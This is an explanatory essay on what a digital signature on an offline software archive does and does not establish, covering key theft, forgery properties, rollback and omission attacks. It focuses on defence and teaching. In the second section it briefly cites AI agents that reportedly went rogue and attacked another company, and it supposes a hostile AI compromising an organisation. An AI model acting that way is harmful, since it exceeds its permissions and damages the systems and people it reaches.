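# What a signed software archive cannot prove about itself: authorship, completeness, freshness and clean origins

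## What a digital signature on an archive establishes

A digital signature is a short piece of data that someone computes from a file with a secret key and anyone else can check with a matching public key. Software companies sign the programs they release, and phones and laptops check those signatures before installing an update. Signatures work just as well on an archive, which is a fixed collection of software stored for later use. For example, an organisation can gather the programs it would need to rebuild its computers, sign the collection, write it to a disc and lock the disc in a safe.

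People keep a signed software archive offline so that an attacker on the network can't reach it. Suppose a hostile AI has compromised an organisation's ordinary computers, and perhaps the servers that supply their software, and nobody knows which machines are still clean. There is a small precedent for this: OpenAI's agents went rogue in July 2026 and targeted the company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). Someone at the organisation takes the archive disc from the safe and checks its signature, which verifies.

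Suppose archive number 7 is a disc with a label dated 1 March 2026. It holds a compiler (the program that turns human-readable source code into something a computer can run), an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware), a set of security patches, and a list of revoked keys, which nobody should trust any more. The public key for checking the signature is printed on the case. The sealer is whoever listed the files, signed the list and put the disc into storage. The opener is the person who now holds the disc and must decide whether to install what is on it. The opener learns something from the successful check, but less than the word "valid" on a screen suggests, and how much depends on how the check works.

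### Digests

A hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns a string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a very common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line note or a whole operating system. The function uses no secret, so anyone with the file can recompute its digest.

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, requires a hash function to be one-way and collision-resistant. One-way means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest fixed in advance. Collision-resistant means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Such pairs do exist, because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, so the standard requires only that they be impractical to find.

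Signed software needs the second property because an attacker may get to supply some of the files. Suppose an attacker can build a harmless compiler and a malicious one with the same digest. The attacker gets the harmless compiler into the archive, waits for the sealer to sign, and later swaps in the malicious one. Every check still succeeds. This was a concern with MD5, an older hash function that was popular for code signing. *Vulnerability of software integrity and code signing applications to chosen-prefix collisions* warns that once collisions are possible, a "miscreant" can commit to several files with one digest. An attacker who had no part in making the original file has a harder task, because they must match the digest of someone else's file.

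SHA-256 has not been broken so far. The function has 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by attacking versions with fewer. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made collisions practical for 35 steps, up from 31. Their follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (2026), reduced the work for 36 steps to about 2^58 operations, which is feasible. It also gave an attack on 38 steps, but the roughly 2^104 operations required make it impractical. A brute-force search for a collision in the full function takes around 2^128 operations.

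### One signature for many files

The sealer usually computes each file's digest, writes the file names and digests into a list, and signs that list, which is called the manifest. This means the sealer doesn't need to sign the compiler, the kernel and the other files one at a time.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, distributes its software this way, with one extra layer. According to *APT-SECURE(8)*, the manual page for the signature checks in Debian's installer, files named Packages list the digests of the software packages, and a single file named Release lists the digests of the Packages files. The archive's key signs only the Release file, so one signature covers every package in the collection.

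To check archive number 7, the opener verifies the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the digest of each file on the disc and compares it with the one in the manifest. If anyone has changed even one bit of the kernel, its digest will not match. If the list of revoked keys has been deleted, its manifest entry will have no corresponding file. The signature does not cover files that are on the disc but not in the manifest, so a careful opener ignores them.

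A Merkle tree (after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle) does the same job with a single digest at the top. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. For the four items in archive number 7, the sealer computes

- c = H(compiler), k = H(kernel), p = H(patches), r = H(revoked keys)
- x = H(c ‖ k) and y = H(p ‖ r)
- root = H(x ‖ y)

and signs the root. To see why this one value pins down all four items, suppose someone swaps in a different kernel and the root comes out the same. Perhaps the new kernel has the same digest k as the old one, which is a collision. If not, k has changed. Then either x has stayed the same although its input changed, which is a collision too, or x has changed as well, and the unchanged root is itself the collision. Whoever can alter a file without altering the root has therefore broken the hash function. Aulbach, Düzlü and colleagues, in *Hash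 your Keys before Signing*, rely on the same property when they analyse a signature scheme with a Merkle tree inside it.

The tree also lets someone check one file with little extra data. Someone who has only the kernel and the signed root needs two more values, c and y, to recompute the root and compare. With a million files, the check needs about twenty extra values, or 640 bytes. For a disc with four items, the saving is too small to matter, and a plain manifest works fine. The tree is useful when a person must show that one file belongs to a huge collection and the other party doesn't have the full list.

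### Keys, signing and verifying

A signature scheme has three parts, which Aulbach and colleagues write as KGen, Sign and Verify. KGen produces a private key sk, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching public key pk, which anyone may have. Sign(sk, m) takes the private key and a message m and returns a signature s. Verify(pk, m, s) returns 1 if the signature fits the message and the public key, and 0 if it doesn't. For archive number 7, m is the manifest. In RSA and ECDSA, two of the schemes that NIST approves, the signer computes a digest of m and then applies the private key to the digest.

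The private key must stay secret, because anyone who gets it can sign as the owner does. The public key can be shared freely, but it must be protected from replacement. An attacker who can put a new key on the case of archive number 7 can sign any manifest with the matching private key, and the opener's check will succeed.

So the opener needs a reason to connect the key with a person or an organisation. On the internet this is usually a certificate, a statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner, signed by a certification authority that both sides trust. To check the certificate, the opener needs the authority's public key, which must also have come from somewhere. Archive number 7 has only the print on its case to link the key to an owner. NIST permits arrangements other than certificates if the people relying on them judge them good enough.

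The standard also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is the mathematical check alone, which is all that the person with the disc has done so far. Validation adds assurance that the claimed signer owns the key pair, that the public key is mathematically sound, and that the owner has the private key. NIST points out that without the first assurance, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. *Santa's signatures part 1* (Moore, 2021) makes the same point with a holiday card, which anybody can sign "Santa Claus".

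### What counts as a forgery

All of this depends on the claim that nobody can produce a signature that verifies without the private key. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) introduced the precise version of this claim and criticized people for calling schemes "secure" without specifying what they were secure against.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest ranked attacks on digital signatures by what the attacker can see. In the most severe, the adaptive chosen-message attack, the attacker can have the real signer sign any message, choosing each one after studying the earlier signatures. They give a notary public as a realistic example, since a notary must sign more or less whatever clients bring in. Someone who signs a disc full of other people's software is in a similar position.

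They also ranked the ways to break a scheme. The worst is computing the private key. Next comes finding some other efficient method that signs just as well, and then forging a signature on one particular message that the enemy picked beforehand. The mildest is existential forgery, a valid signature on any new message whatever, even a meaningless one. The standard security notion today, existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, demands that the most severe attack should fail to achieve even the mildest break. *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* sets it out as a game between an attacker and an honest challenger:

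1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key pk.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on messages m₁, …, m_q of its own choosing, one after another, and receives them.
3. The attacker outputs a message m* and a signature s*. It wins if m* is not among the messages from step 2 and Verify(pk, m*, s*) = 1.

The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. For Goldwasser and colleagues, an attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter (roughly, the key size), and an attack succeeds if its chance of winning is at least one over some polynomial in that parameter. In a stronger version of the game, the attacker also wins by producing a new signature on a message that was already signed. This hardly matters for an archive, because a second signature on the same manifest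 would still cover the same files.

Step 3 requires m* to be new, so the guarantee covers only messages that the key's holder never signed. Getting the real signer to sign something is not forgery under this definition, and Goldwasser and colleagues say so, comparing it to passing around an authentic handwritten signature. If an attacker tricks the sealer into signing a manifest that includes a bad compiler, the attacker has not won the game and the scheme has not failed.

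Unforgeability is also an assumption about particular mathematics. It covers only honestly generated keys, and it can fail. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

### What the opener may conclude

Grant the opener everything: a sound signature scheme, a sound hash function, the right public key, and an honest verifier, meaning the program and machine that do the checking. Then Verify(pk, m, s) = 1 supports this statement:

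*Someone able to use the private key that matches pk signed this digest, at some unknown time before now.*

"Someone able to use the private key" could be the sealer, a colleague with access to the signing machine, a thief with a copy of the key, or an intruder who never saw the key but could make the machine sign. If an outside party generated the key pair for the sealer, that party also knew the private key, and NIST notes that the owner has to trust that party not to impersonate the owner.

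Signing a digest means running an algorithm on a number. Because the hash is collision resistant, whoever opens the archive can match that number to the exact bits of the compiler and the kernel. But a person can sign a digest without having read, tested or even opened the files behind it. MIT's *Software Trust* (2023), a set of course notes, separates the problem of knowing that a machine is running the software its user expects from the problem of knowing that the software is any good. A signature helps with the first problem.

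The label is dated 1 March 2026, and the manifest may well contain the same date. Barker (2009) warns in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance that anyone used the key at that time, unless there is independent reason to trust the clock. A thief who stole the key in August 2026 could type "1 March 2026" into a new manifest and sign it, and the signature would still verify. The signature alone establishes only that the signing came before the check.

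A failed check is weak evidence too. It can result from tampering, but also from a scratched disc, a typing error in the public key or a faulty verifier.

### Before sealing, in storage, at opening

An attacker can interfere with archive number 7 during three periods. The first runs from the writing of the software to the signing. During this period, the attacker can target the programmers, the outside code they build on, the machines that compile the software, the sealer's computer, or the sealer's choice of what to include. The second is storage, from the signing until someone takes the disc out of the safe. The third is the opening, when a machine reads the disc, runs the check and reports a result.

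The signature is most useful while the archive is in storage. Suppose an attacker has the disc for a night. If they alter the kernel, its digest no longer matches the manifest. If they edit the manifest to match the altered kernel, the sealer's signature no longer verifies. They can sign the edited manifest with their own key, but that signature fails the check against the key on the case, so they must replace the case too. Unless they break the cryptography or change the key that the opener relies on, they cannot alter the signed contents unnoticed. They can still destroy the disc, since a signature can reveal damage but not repair it. They can also replace the disc with archive number 6, which has its own valid signature. The signature check doesn't detect this substitution because neither archive has been altered.

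The signature does not protect against tampering before sealing or at the opening. If an attacker alters the files before sealing, the digests include the alterations and the signature protects them like the rest of the archive. Debian's system has the same limit. Its signatures stop someone who takes over one of the mirrors, the servers that hold copies of the software, but according to Arch Linux's *APT-SECURE(8)*, a copy of the same manual, they do not defend against a compromise of the master server that does the signing, or of the signing key. At the opening, an attacker who controls the verifying machine can make it display "valid" for any disc without breaking the cryptography. This is a pressing worry after an attack on an organisation's ordinary computers.

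The signature therefore fully rules out only one attack, alteration of the contents during storage. The opener of archive number 7 still has four questions. Who used the key, and did they write any of this software or only pack it? Did the sealer leave out something the opener needs, such as a patch or an entry in the list of revoked keys? Is there a newer archive, number 8? Did the compiler already contain a backdoor (a hidden function that gives someone unauthorised access or control) when the sealer computed its digest?

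## Who signed: key holder, person and author

When a screen shows "signed by X", people tend to read it as one fact. It combines four claims:

1. Use: someone applied X's private key to this manifest.
2. Control: X, and nobody else, had command of the key at that moment.
3. Intent: X meant to sign these particular contents.
4. Authorship: X wrote them.

A valid signature supports the claim that a particular key was used to sign the archive. Claims that the key's owner controlled it, meant to sign the archive or wrote its contents depend on people and machines, and any of them can be false even when the signature check succeeds.

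### Stolen keys, automated signing and other people's code

In January 2026 attackers appear to have used an antivirus company's signature to infect its own customers. MicroWorld Technologies makes the antivirus program eScan, which downloads updates from the company's servers. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), citing the security firm Morphisec, reported that some of those updates contained malware on 20 January. A doctored eScan program replaced the real one and installed a backdoor with full remote access. The malware also blocked the computer's connection to eScan's update servers, so MicroWorld could no longer send a repair. Morphisec alleged that the attackers had signed the malicious files with a compromised eScan certificate, which made them look genuine.

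If that is right, someone used MicroWorld's key, and the claims of control, intent and authorship were all false. A certificate is public, so "compromised" must mean that the attackers could use the matching private key. The clean-up depends on whether they copied the key or only reached a machine that could sign with it. Cutting off the machine stops an intruder who has no copy, but a thief with a copy can keep making signatures that verifiers accept until they stop trusting the key. Morphisec advised eScan's users to revoke that trust. Someone who opens the archive offline may never see such advice, and the list of revoked keys in archive number 7 can't include a key whose theft was discovered after the archive was sealed.

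When signing is automated, a signature is weak evidence that anyone meant to approve a particular file. On many projects, a server compiles each new version and passes it to a signing service, and no person looks at the result. Sigstore, a widely used system for signing open-source software, can issue a certificate to an automated workflow as well as to an email address, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*. The project's owners may have full control of the process without having considered a particular file, because they meant to sign whatever the workflow produced. An intruder who adds one line to the build script can therefore get a valid signature on a malicious program without access to the key.

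Even if the sealer of archive number 7 guarded the key, chose every file and signed on purpose, the sealer did not write the compiler or the kernel, which are the work of thousands of other people. Nobody has lied, but the opener may trust the kernel as much as they trust the sealer. The sealer can reduce this confusion by adding a note to the manifest, such as "I copied this compiler from the developers' website on 12 February and did not test it". The signature covers the note too, but does not prove that it is true.

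The sealer can also store the developers' own signatures next to their files. This gives the opener a key closer to the authors, if the opener got the developers' public keys from somewhere other than the disc. Even then, some of the four claims can be true while others are false. A release manager who signs a kernel has usually written only a small part of it, and a hijacker may have taken over the manager's account.

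### One signature, two public keys

Even the claim that a particular key was used needs some care, because a signature can verify under more than one public key. A scheme can be unforgeable and still let an attacker create a second key under which an existing signature verifies, because the unforgeability game involves only one public key.

RSA allows it. An RSA public key consists of a modulus n, which is the product of secret primes, and an exponent e. A signature s fits a digest h if s^e leaves the remainder h when divided by n, written s^e mod n = h. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, the sealer's public key is n = 33 and e = 13, the private exponent is 17, and the manifest has the digest 8. The sealer computes 8^17 mod 33 = 2, so the signature is 2. The opener computes 2^13 = 8192, which is 248 × 33 + 8, so the remainder is 8 and matches the digest.

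Months later an attacker picks n = 55 and e = 3. Since 2^3 = 8, the sealer's signature verifies for the same digest under the attacker's key. The attacker also has the matching private exponent, 27, and can use it to sign other manifests. If the attacker picks e = 7 instead, 2^7 = 128 = 2 × 55 + 18, so the old signature verifies for the digest 18, which could belong to a different manifest.

At real key sizes, the attacker can't find the exponent by trying small numbers, but they can choose primes p and q such that p − 1 and q − 1 have only small factors. They can then easily find one exponent that turns s into h modulo p and another that does so modulo q, and combine the two into one. Finding such exponents, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is very hard for ordinary large primes.

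An early version of the protocol behind Let's Encrypt, a free certification authority, was vulnerable to this attack. *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. Applicants showed that they ran a website by placing a signed challenge on it. An attacker could take a signed challenge left by the real owner, construct a new key pair under which its signature verified, and claim the signature as their own. The authority would then issue the attacker a certificate for the owner's website.

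Someone who tries to identify the signer from a signature alone can be fooled. Suppose a newspaper printed the signature on archive number 7 in March 2026 but left out the public key. In August an impostor could make a new key, show that the printed signature verifies under it, and claim to have sealed the archive. An opener who already has the right public key is safe from this, because they check against that key alone.

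### Three properties beyond unforgeability

Pornin and Stern named the missing property exclusive ownership in 2005. Cremers and colleagues later studied it with two related properties. In *The Role of Message-Bound Signatures for the Beyond UnForgeability Features*, Düzlü and Struck define each of the three properties as a game that no efficient attacker should win with more than a negligible chance.

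An attacker trying to break exclusive ownership receives an honest public key pk and signatures on messages of their choice. They win by producing a different public key pk′ and a message m′ such that one of those signatures s satisfies Verify(pk′, m′, s) = 1. Since m′ may be the message originally signed or a new one, both of the attacker's toy keys would win.

A signature scheme is message-bound if an attacker cannot feasibly produce a public key and a single signature that is valid for two different messages. Because the attacker makes the key, this property protects people against a dishonest signer. Cremers and colleagues note that ECDSA, the common signature scheme based on elliptic curves, lacks it. A dishonest sealer using ECDSA could prepare two manifests, publish one signature that fits both in March, and decide in August which manifest to claim it was for.

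A signature scheme is non-resignable if someone who sees a signature but not the message cannot produce a signature on the same message under their own key. Plain RSA fails because anyone can recover the digest from the signature and the public key (2^13 mod 33 = 8) and sign it themselves. They could then claim to have vouched for an archive whose contents they have never seen. Non-resignability has proved hard to define because a realistic attacker knows something about the message. The original definition allowed this knowledge to include the signature the attacker was trying to produce, so no scheme could satisfy it. Cremers and colleagues corrected the definition in October 2023.

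As a remedy, Pornin and Stern proposed signing H(pk, m), a digest of the public key and the message together. In the toy example, the attacker relied on the digest staying at 8 while they searched for a key. If the hash includes the key, every change of key changes the digest unpredictably. The signer and the verifier each do one extra hash computation, and the signature stays the same size.

The remedy fails if the scheme has weak keys, meaning public keys under which some signature is valid for practically every message. Changing the digest then doesn't stop the attacker. Cremers and colleagues therefore proposed a stronger version, the BUFF transform, in which the signer also attaches the digest to the signature, and the verifier recomputes the digest and compares the two. This makes the signature longer by one digest and provides all three properties.

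Düzlü and Struck showed that the lighter remedy is enough for exclusive ownership and for a weak form of non-resignability if the scheme already has message-bound signatures. The proof loses some strength because it turns an attack that succeeds with probability ε against the new scheme into one that succeeds with probability only about ε² against the old. However, they found that an attacker who may create both public keys can defeat the remedy in a scheme called UOV, although they know of no real situation where this would matter.

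Some newer schemes have these properties built in. Cremers and colleagues proved all three for Dilithium, the design that became NIST's standard ML-DSA, and found attacks on two of the three for Falcon, a competing scheme. With older schemes, a sealer can get much of the benefit by writing the public key into the manifest, as long as the opener compares it with the key used to check the signature. This ties the signature to a key but doesn't identify the person who signed.

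### The Sigstore flaw

On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed that Sigstore, a signing system designed to make key theft less damaging, had accepted a weak key. For each job, a Sigstore signer creates a new key pair and presents a login token for an email account or a workflow to get a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The signer then signs the file and throws the private key away. People usually check the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they also need a timestamp or an entry in a public log as evidence that the signature existed before the certificate expired.

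The flaw involved Ed25519, a signature scheme in which public keys are points on an elliptic curve. Points can be added together, and one of them, the identity point, behaves like zero: adding it changes nothing, and every multiple of it is the identity point again. The private key corresponds to a number a, and the public key is A = a·B, where B is a fixed point that everyone knows. A signature on a message M consists of a point R and a number S. The verifier accepts it if

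S·B = R + H(R, A, M)·A

The message enters the equation only through the hash, which only multiplies the public key A. If A is the identity point, that term vanishes for every message, and the equation reduces to S·B = R. Setting S to 0 and R to the identity point satisfies it. The same 64-byte string is therefore a valid signature on every file under that key, and anyone can produce it without a secret. Ed25519 already hashes the public key together with the message, as Pornin and Stern recommended, but this does not protect against the weak key.

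The weak key alone would have let a thief sign for only ten minutes, but the timestamp removed that limit. An attacker with one stolen login token could get a certificate for the identity point and have the fixed signature timestamped before the certificate expired. Because Sigstore's timestamp covers the signature, and the signature was the same for every file, the attacker could attach the old certificate, signature and timestamp to a program written a year later. A verifier would conclude that the victim had signed the program while the certificate was valid. Chainguard points out that neither the odd key nor the timestamping was broken on its own, which is why tests of the separate parts had missed the problem.

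Chainguard found the flaw with an AI-driven testing tool and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day, and a public advisory followed on 3 December. Verifiers can prevent this kind of attack by refusing the identity point and the few other points that are almost as bad. Someone opening the archive offline has to consider which verifier they are using, because a copy of Sigstore's software stored in a safe before 22 November 2026 doesn't have the fix.

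### Signatures that weaken with age

The signature on archive number 7 has to resist forgery until someone opens the disc, whereas a website's certificate has to resist it only for months. The disc may stay unopened for decades, and its signature scheme stays the same while attacks improve. Once people can work out the private key from the public one, anyone can forge the sealer's signature. An old signature can still be useful as evidence if a timestamp shows that it was made before then.

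RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring n. In the toy example, anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can compute (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 and then find the private exponent, 17, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 13 and divided by 20. Two much larger challenge numbers, RSA-260 (862 bits) and RSA-896 (896 bits), were factored in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. These records are a reason for caution about very old archives, but they don't endanger modern keys, because keys in serious use have at least 2,048 bits and the difficulty of factoring rises steeply with length.

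Researchers at UC San Diego and Inria Nancy in France have found a cheaper attack that works under special conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the approximate number of operations:

| RSA key length | Earlier estimate | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
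| 4,096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

The attack needs a machine that applies the private key to any number the attacker sends, without first hashing the input and padding it into a fixed format. The attacker has to send billions of such requests and then do the computation in the table. A state could perform 2^65 operations, but 2^90 is still far beyond its capacity. The attack doesn't work against an offline key that has signed seven properly padded manifests.

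Signing services are more exposed. Many keep their keys in hardware modules that never reveal them, and some of these modules perform the raw RSA operation on request. The researchers tried their method on one such product line, Thales Luna. In principle, an intruder could query a module for a while, leave, and later forge signatures without it, even though the key never left the module.

New signature schemes can fail suddenly because fewer people have studied them. HAWK was still a candidate for a US signature standard after two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Strength is measured in bits, so halving it reduces the work needed to break a key to its square root. The model worked for 60 hours,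 and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

ML-DSA has held up better. It is one of the signature schemes that NIST standardised because a large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves. Its security depends on how hard it is to find certain short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that in theory solves some problems of this type much faster.

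CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, explains why the new algorithm doesn't threaten ML-DSA at present. The algorithm's advantage grows with the size of each structured block in the lattice, but ML-DSA keeps that size fixed at 256 and gains strength by adding more blocks. Against even the smallest version of ML-DSA, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, much more than older attacks need. Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers, but called the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future", as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

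### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's release, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that American AI companies had disclosed other findings that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name an algorithm. A US official confirmed that the warning was not about the published lattice work, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

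The NSA also published technical advice that day, and cryptographers searched it for clues. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These include P-256, the usual choice for ECDSA, and the curve behind Ed25519. The NSA had told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for the family of schemes that includes Ed25519. The list left out RSA, and the NSA accepted 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as a stopgap for the most important keys. Valsorda also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would be no threat without a machine to run it.

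The list is weaker evidence than it appears, because a general clean-up could have produced the same one. The NSA asked organisations to look for anything outside its approved suites, and it had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015. But other evidence points to P-256 too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning that an attack beats its intended strength, even if that attack is impractical.

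Google then announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that, from 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' keys that use ECDSA with P-256. People who visit a site that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Mozilla is also moving away from P-256, but it has set no date and said it had no inside information. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) covers both announcements. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told its reporters that the curves were probably "partially weakened" and that nothing suggested a practical break today.

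AI companies are known to have found something that affects cryptography in use, and the US government and several large firms take it seriously. The affected algorithm, the resources the attack needs and the kind of computer it requires are not public. Nobody has published a practical attack on full-size P-256, Ed25519 or 2,048-bit RSA. NIST's statement of 3 December (NIST, 2026) added little. According to Soghoian's summary, NIST remains confident in its post-quantum standards and will soon bring forward the retirement dates of the older standards, but it named no algorithm.

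If the key on the case of archive number 7 is P-256, the sealer shouldn't wait for the details. They can take out the disc, check it on a machine they trust, and sign the same manifest again with a different scheme. This works only while the old signature is still good evidence or the sealer has another way to recognise the disc. After a practical break, signing a forged manifest would make matters worse.

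### Several signers, several schemes, or only a hash function

One defence against key theft is to have several people sign and to require a minimum number of valid signatures, called a threshold. Suppose five people sign an archive and the recipient requires at least three valid signatures. If each key has a 10 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others, a thief has about a 0.9 percent chance of getting enough keys. Requiring all five signatures would reduce this to 0.001 percent, but then one lost key would prevent the group from signing the next archive.

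That calculation depends mainly on the keys failing independently. A thief may steal all five in one night if the same administrator manages the computers that hold them, and anyone who breaks P-256 would defeat five P-256 keys together. The opener also needs five authentic public keys and must know the threshold beforehand, since a forger who can print a new case can print on it that any one signature is enough. Five signatures are stronger evidence of intent only if the signers inspect the contents separately. If four of them sign because the first one did, the opener is still relying on one person's judgment. Having five collectors sign also doesn't mean that any of them wrote the kernel.

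Some systems split a single key into shares, so that any three holders can jointly produce one ordinary signature. Whoever opens the archive then has only one public key to manage. But the signature usually doesn't show which three took part, so it is harder to find out later who agreed to what.

Signing with several unrelated schemes protects against a mathematical break in one of them. The sealer could sign the manifest with both 3,072-bit RSA and ML-DSA, and the opener would require both signatures to be valid. A forger would then have to break both RSA, which relies on factoring, and ML-DSA, which relies on lattices. CIRG encourages such combinations, and the December events strengthen the case for them. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. A combination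 avoids relying entirely on either the older or the newer mathematics.

The verifier must require both signatures. If either is enough, a forger can attack whichever scheme is weaker, and the archive is less safe than with one good scheme. The same thing happens if the verifier checks only the signatures it finds, because the forger can leave out the one that is harder to forge. Valsorda argues that internet authentication in general is secure only when the verifier no longer trusts any vulnerable keys. RSA and P-256 would also be a poor pair for a long-lived archive, since one large quantum computer would break both. And if both private keys are stored on the same laptop, a thief who takes it gets both.

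Hash-based signatures avoid number theory and lattices. In the simplest version, due to Leslie Lamport, the sealer prepares to sign a single bit by choosing two random secrets, x₀ and x₁, and publishing their hashes, H(x₀) and H(x₁), as the public key. The sealer then reveals x₀ to sign a 0 or x₁ to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secret and comparing the result with the published hash. To forge the opposite bit, an attacker would have to find an input that produces the other published hash. Signing a 256-bit digest takes 256 such pairs, so with 32-byte secrets the signature is 8,192 bytes long.

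A hash-based signature suits an archive well because the manifest already depends on a hash function such as SHA-256, so a signature built on the same function adds hardly anything new that could fail. The NSA has approved two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, specifically for signing software and firmware (Stern, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*, the lattice attack doesn't affect NIST's hash-based standard, SLH-DSA.

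Each key in Lamport's method can safely sign only once. Signing two manifests with the same key reveals both secrets at about half of the 256 positions, and a forger then needs a manifest whose digest matches the known secrets at the other 128, which is still infeasible. After four manifests only about 32 positions are left, and an ordinary computer can try the 4 billion or so manifests needed to match them. LMS and XMSS therefore collect many one-time keys under a single Merkle root, and the signer has to keep track of which ones they have used. Restoring the signing computer from a backup can set the count back and cause a key to be used twice. SLH-DSA needs no counter, but its signatures are longer, between about 8 and 50 kilobytes. That length is a burden for a phone that checks thousands of signatures a day, but a sealer who signs one disc a year can easily store such a signature, along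 with an RSA signature and the same pair from each of four colleagues.

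## Omission: what the sealer left out

A signature covers only what the sealer signed, so a successful check doesn't show whether files are missing. In an omission attack, someone withholds something the opener needs, while everything present still verifies. A kernel without its security patches starts normally and has a valid signature, but an intruder who knows the old flaws can use them to break in.

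Archive number 7 could lack the right patches for several reasons. A thief may have deleted them from the disc after the sealer signed. The sealer may never have included them. Or someone may have replaced them with the patches from archive number 6, which don't cover the flaws found since then. The Update Framework is a widely used design for software updates, and its *Security* page calls combining files that never belonged together a mix-and-match attack.

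### Separate signatures and a single manifest

Suppose the sealer had signed the compiler, the kernel, the patches and the list of revoked keys one by one, with no manifest. A thief deletes the patches and their signature. The opener finds three files with valid signatures, and nothing on the disc shows that there used to be four. A thief could instead replace the list of revoked keys with the signed list from archive number 6. All four signatures would then be valid, but any key revoked between the two archives would look trustworthy.

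Linux users once faced this problem. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that download and install software. Two of them, YUM and urpmi, relied on a separate signature inside each package, so a malicious mirror could offer any mixture of old and new packages. An attacker had many versions to choose from, since CentOS, a version of Linux that used YUM, had gone through 58,165 versions of 3,020 packages in a year. Getting control of a mirror was also easy. The researchers invented a company and an administrator, rented a server for $200 a month, and got all five Linux distributions they tried to list it as an official mirror, which military and government computers then contacted.

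Mixing software versions can also do damage when none of them contains an old flaw. Uptane's *Threat Model*, for software updates in cars, describes an attacker who shuts down one of a vehicle's computers by making it install incompatible versions.

With one signed manifest, the deleted patches leave a manifest entry without a file, and the borrowed list of revoked keys doesn't match the digest in the manifest. Cappos and colleagues found the same advantage in package managers that sign a single top-level file, because an attacker has to serve everything from the same point in the repository's history. The attacker can still choose an old point, which is a rollback attack.

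The opener's program must go through the manifest and check that each listed file is on the disc. If it only looks up the disc's files in the manifest, it will not notice a deletion. The opener must also refuse a disc that has no manifest, because otherwise the thief can delete the manifest too. Separate signatures are still useful to someone who receives a single file, and Cappos and colleagues recommend using both kinds. In their package manager, the overhead was 2 to 5 percent.

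| What happened to the patches | Separate signatures | One signed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Thief deleted them after sealing | All checks pass | Check fails |
| Someone swapped in an older set | All checks pass | Check fails |
| Sealer never included them | All checks pass | All checks pass |

### Complete relative to the manifest

The bottom row of the table is the difficult case. If the sealer left out the patches before signing, the manifest doesn't list them, and every file it does list is present and correct.

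*BagIt* (Kunze, 2018) specifies an archival format called a "bag", a folder of files with manifests. A bag is complete if every file in the manifests is present and every content file appears in the manifests. It is valid if the digests also match. A librarian who forgets a box of photographs and then writes the manifest has still made a complete and valid bag. Kunze warns that manifests are meant to catch accidental corruption and suggests adding digital signatures to protect against attackers, but a signature would not restore the missing photographs.

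This can happen without malice. Debian and Ubuntu kept their security updates in a separate official repository, and Cappos and colleagues found that popular tools for choosing a faster mirror removed that repository from the computer's settings. People who used these tools were unlikely to get security updates afterwards, although every package they installed was genuine. A sealer who filled an archive from such a computer would unknowingly leave out the patches.

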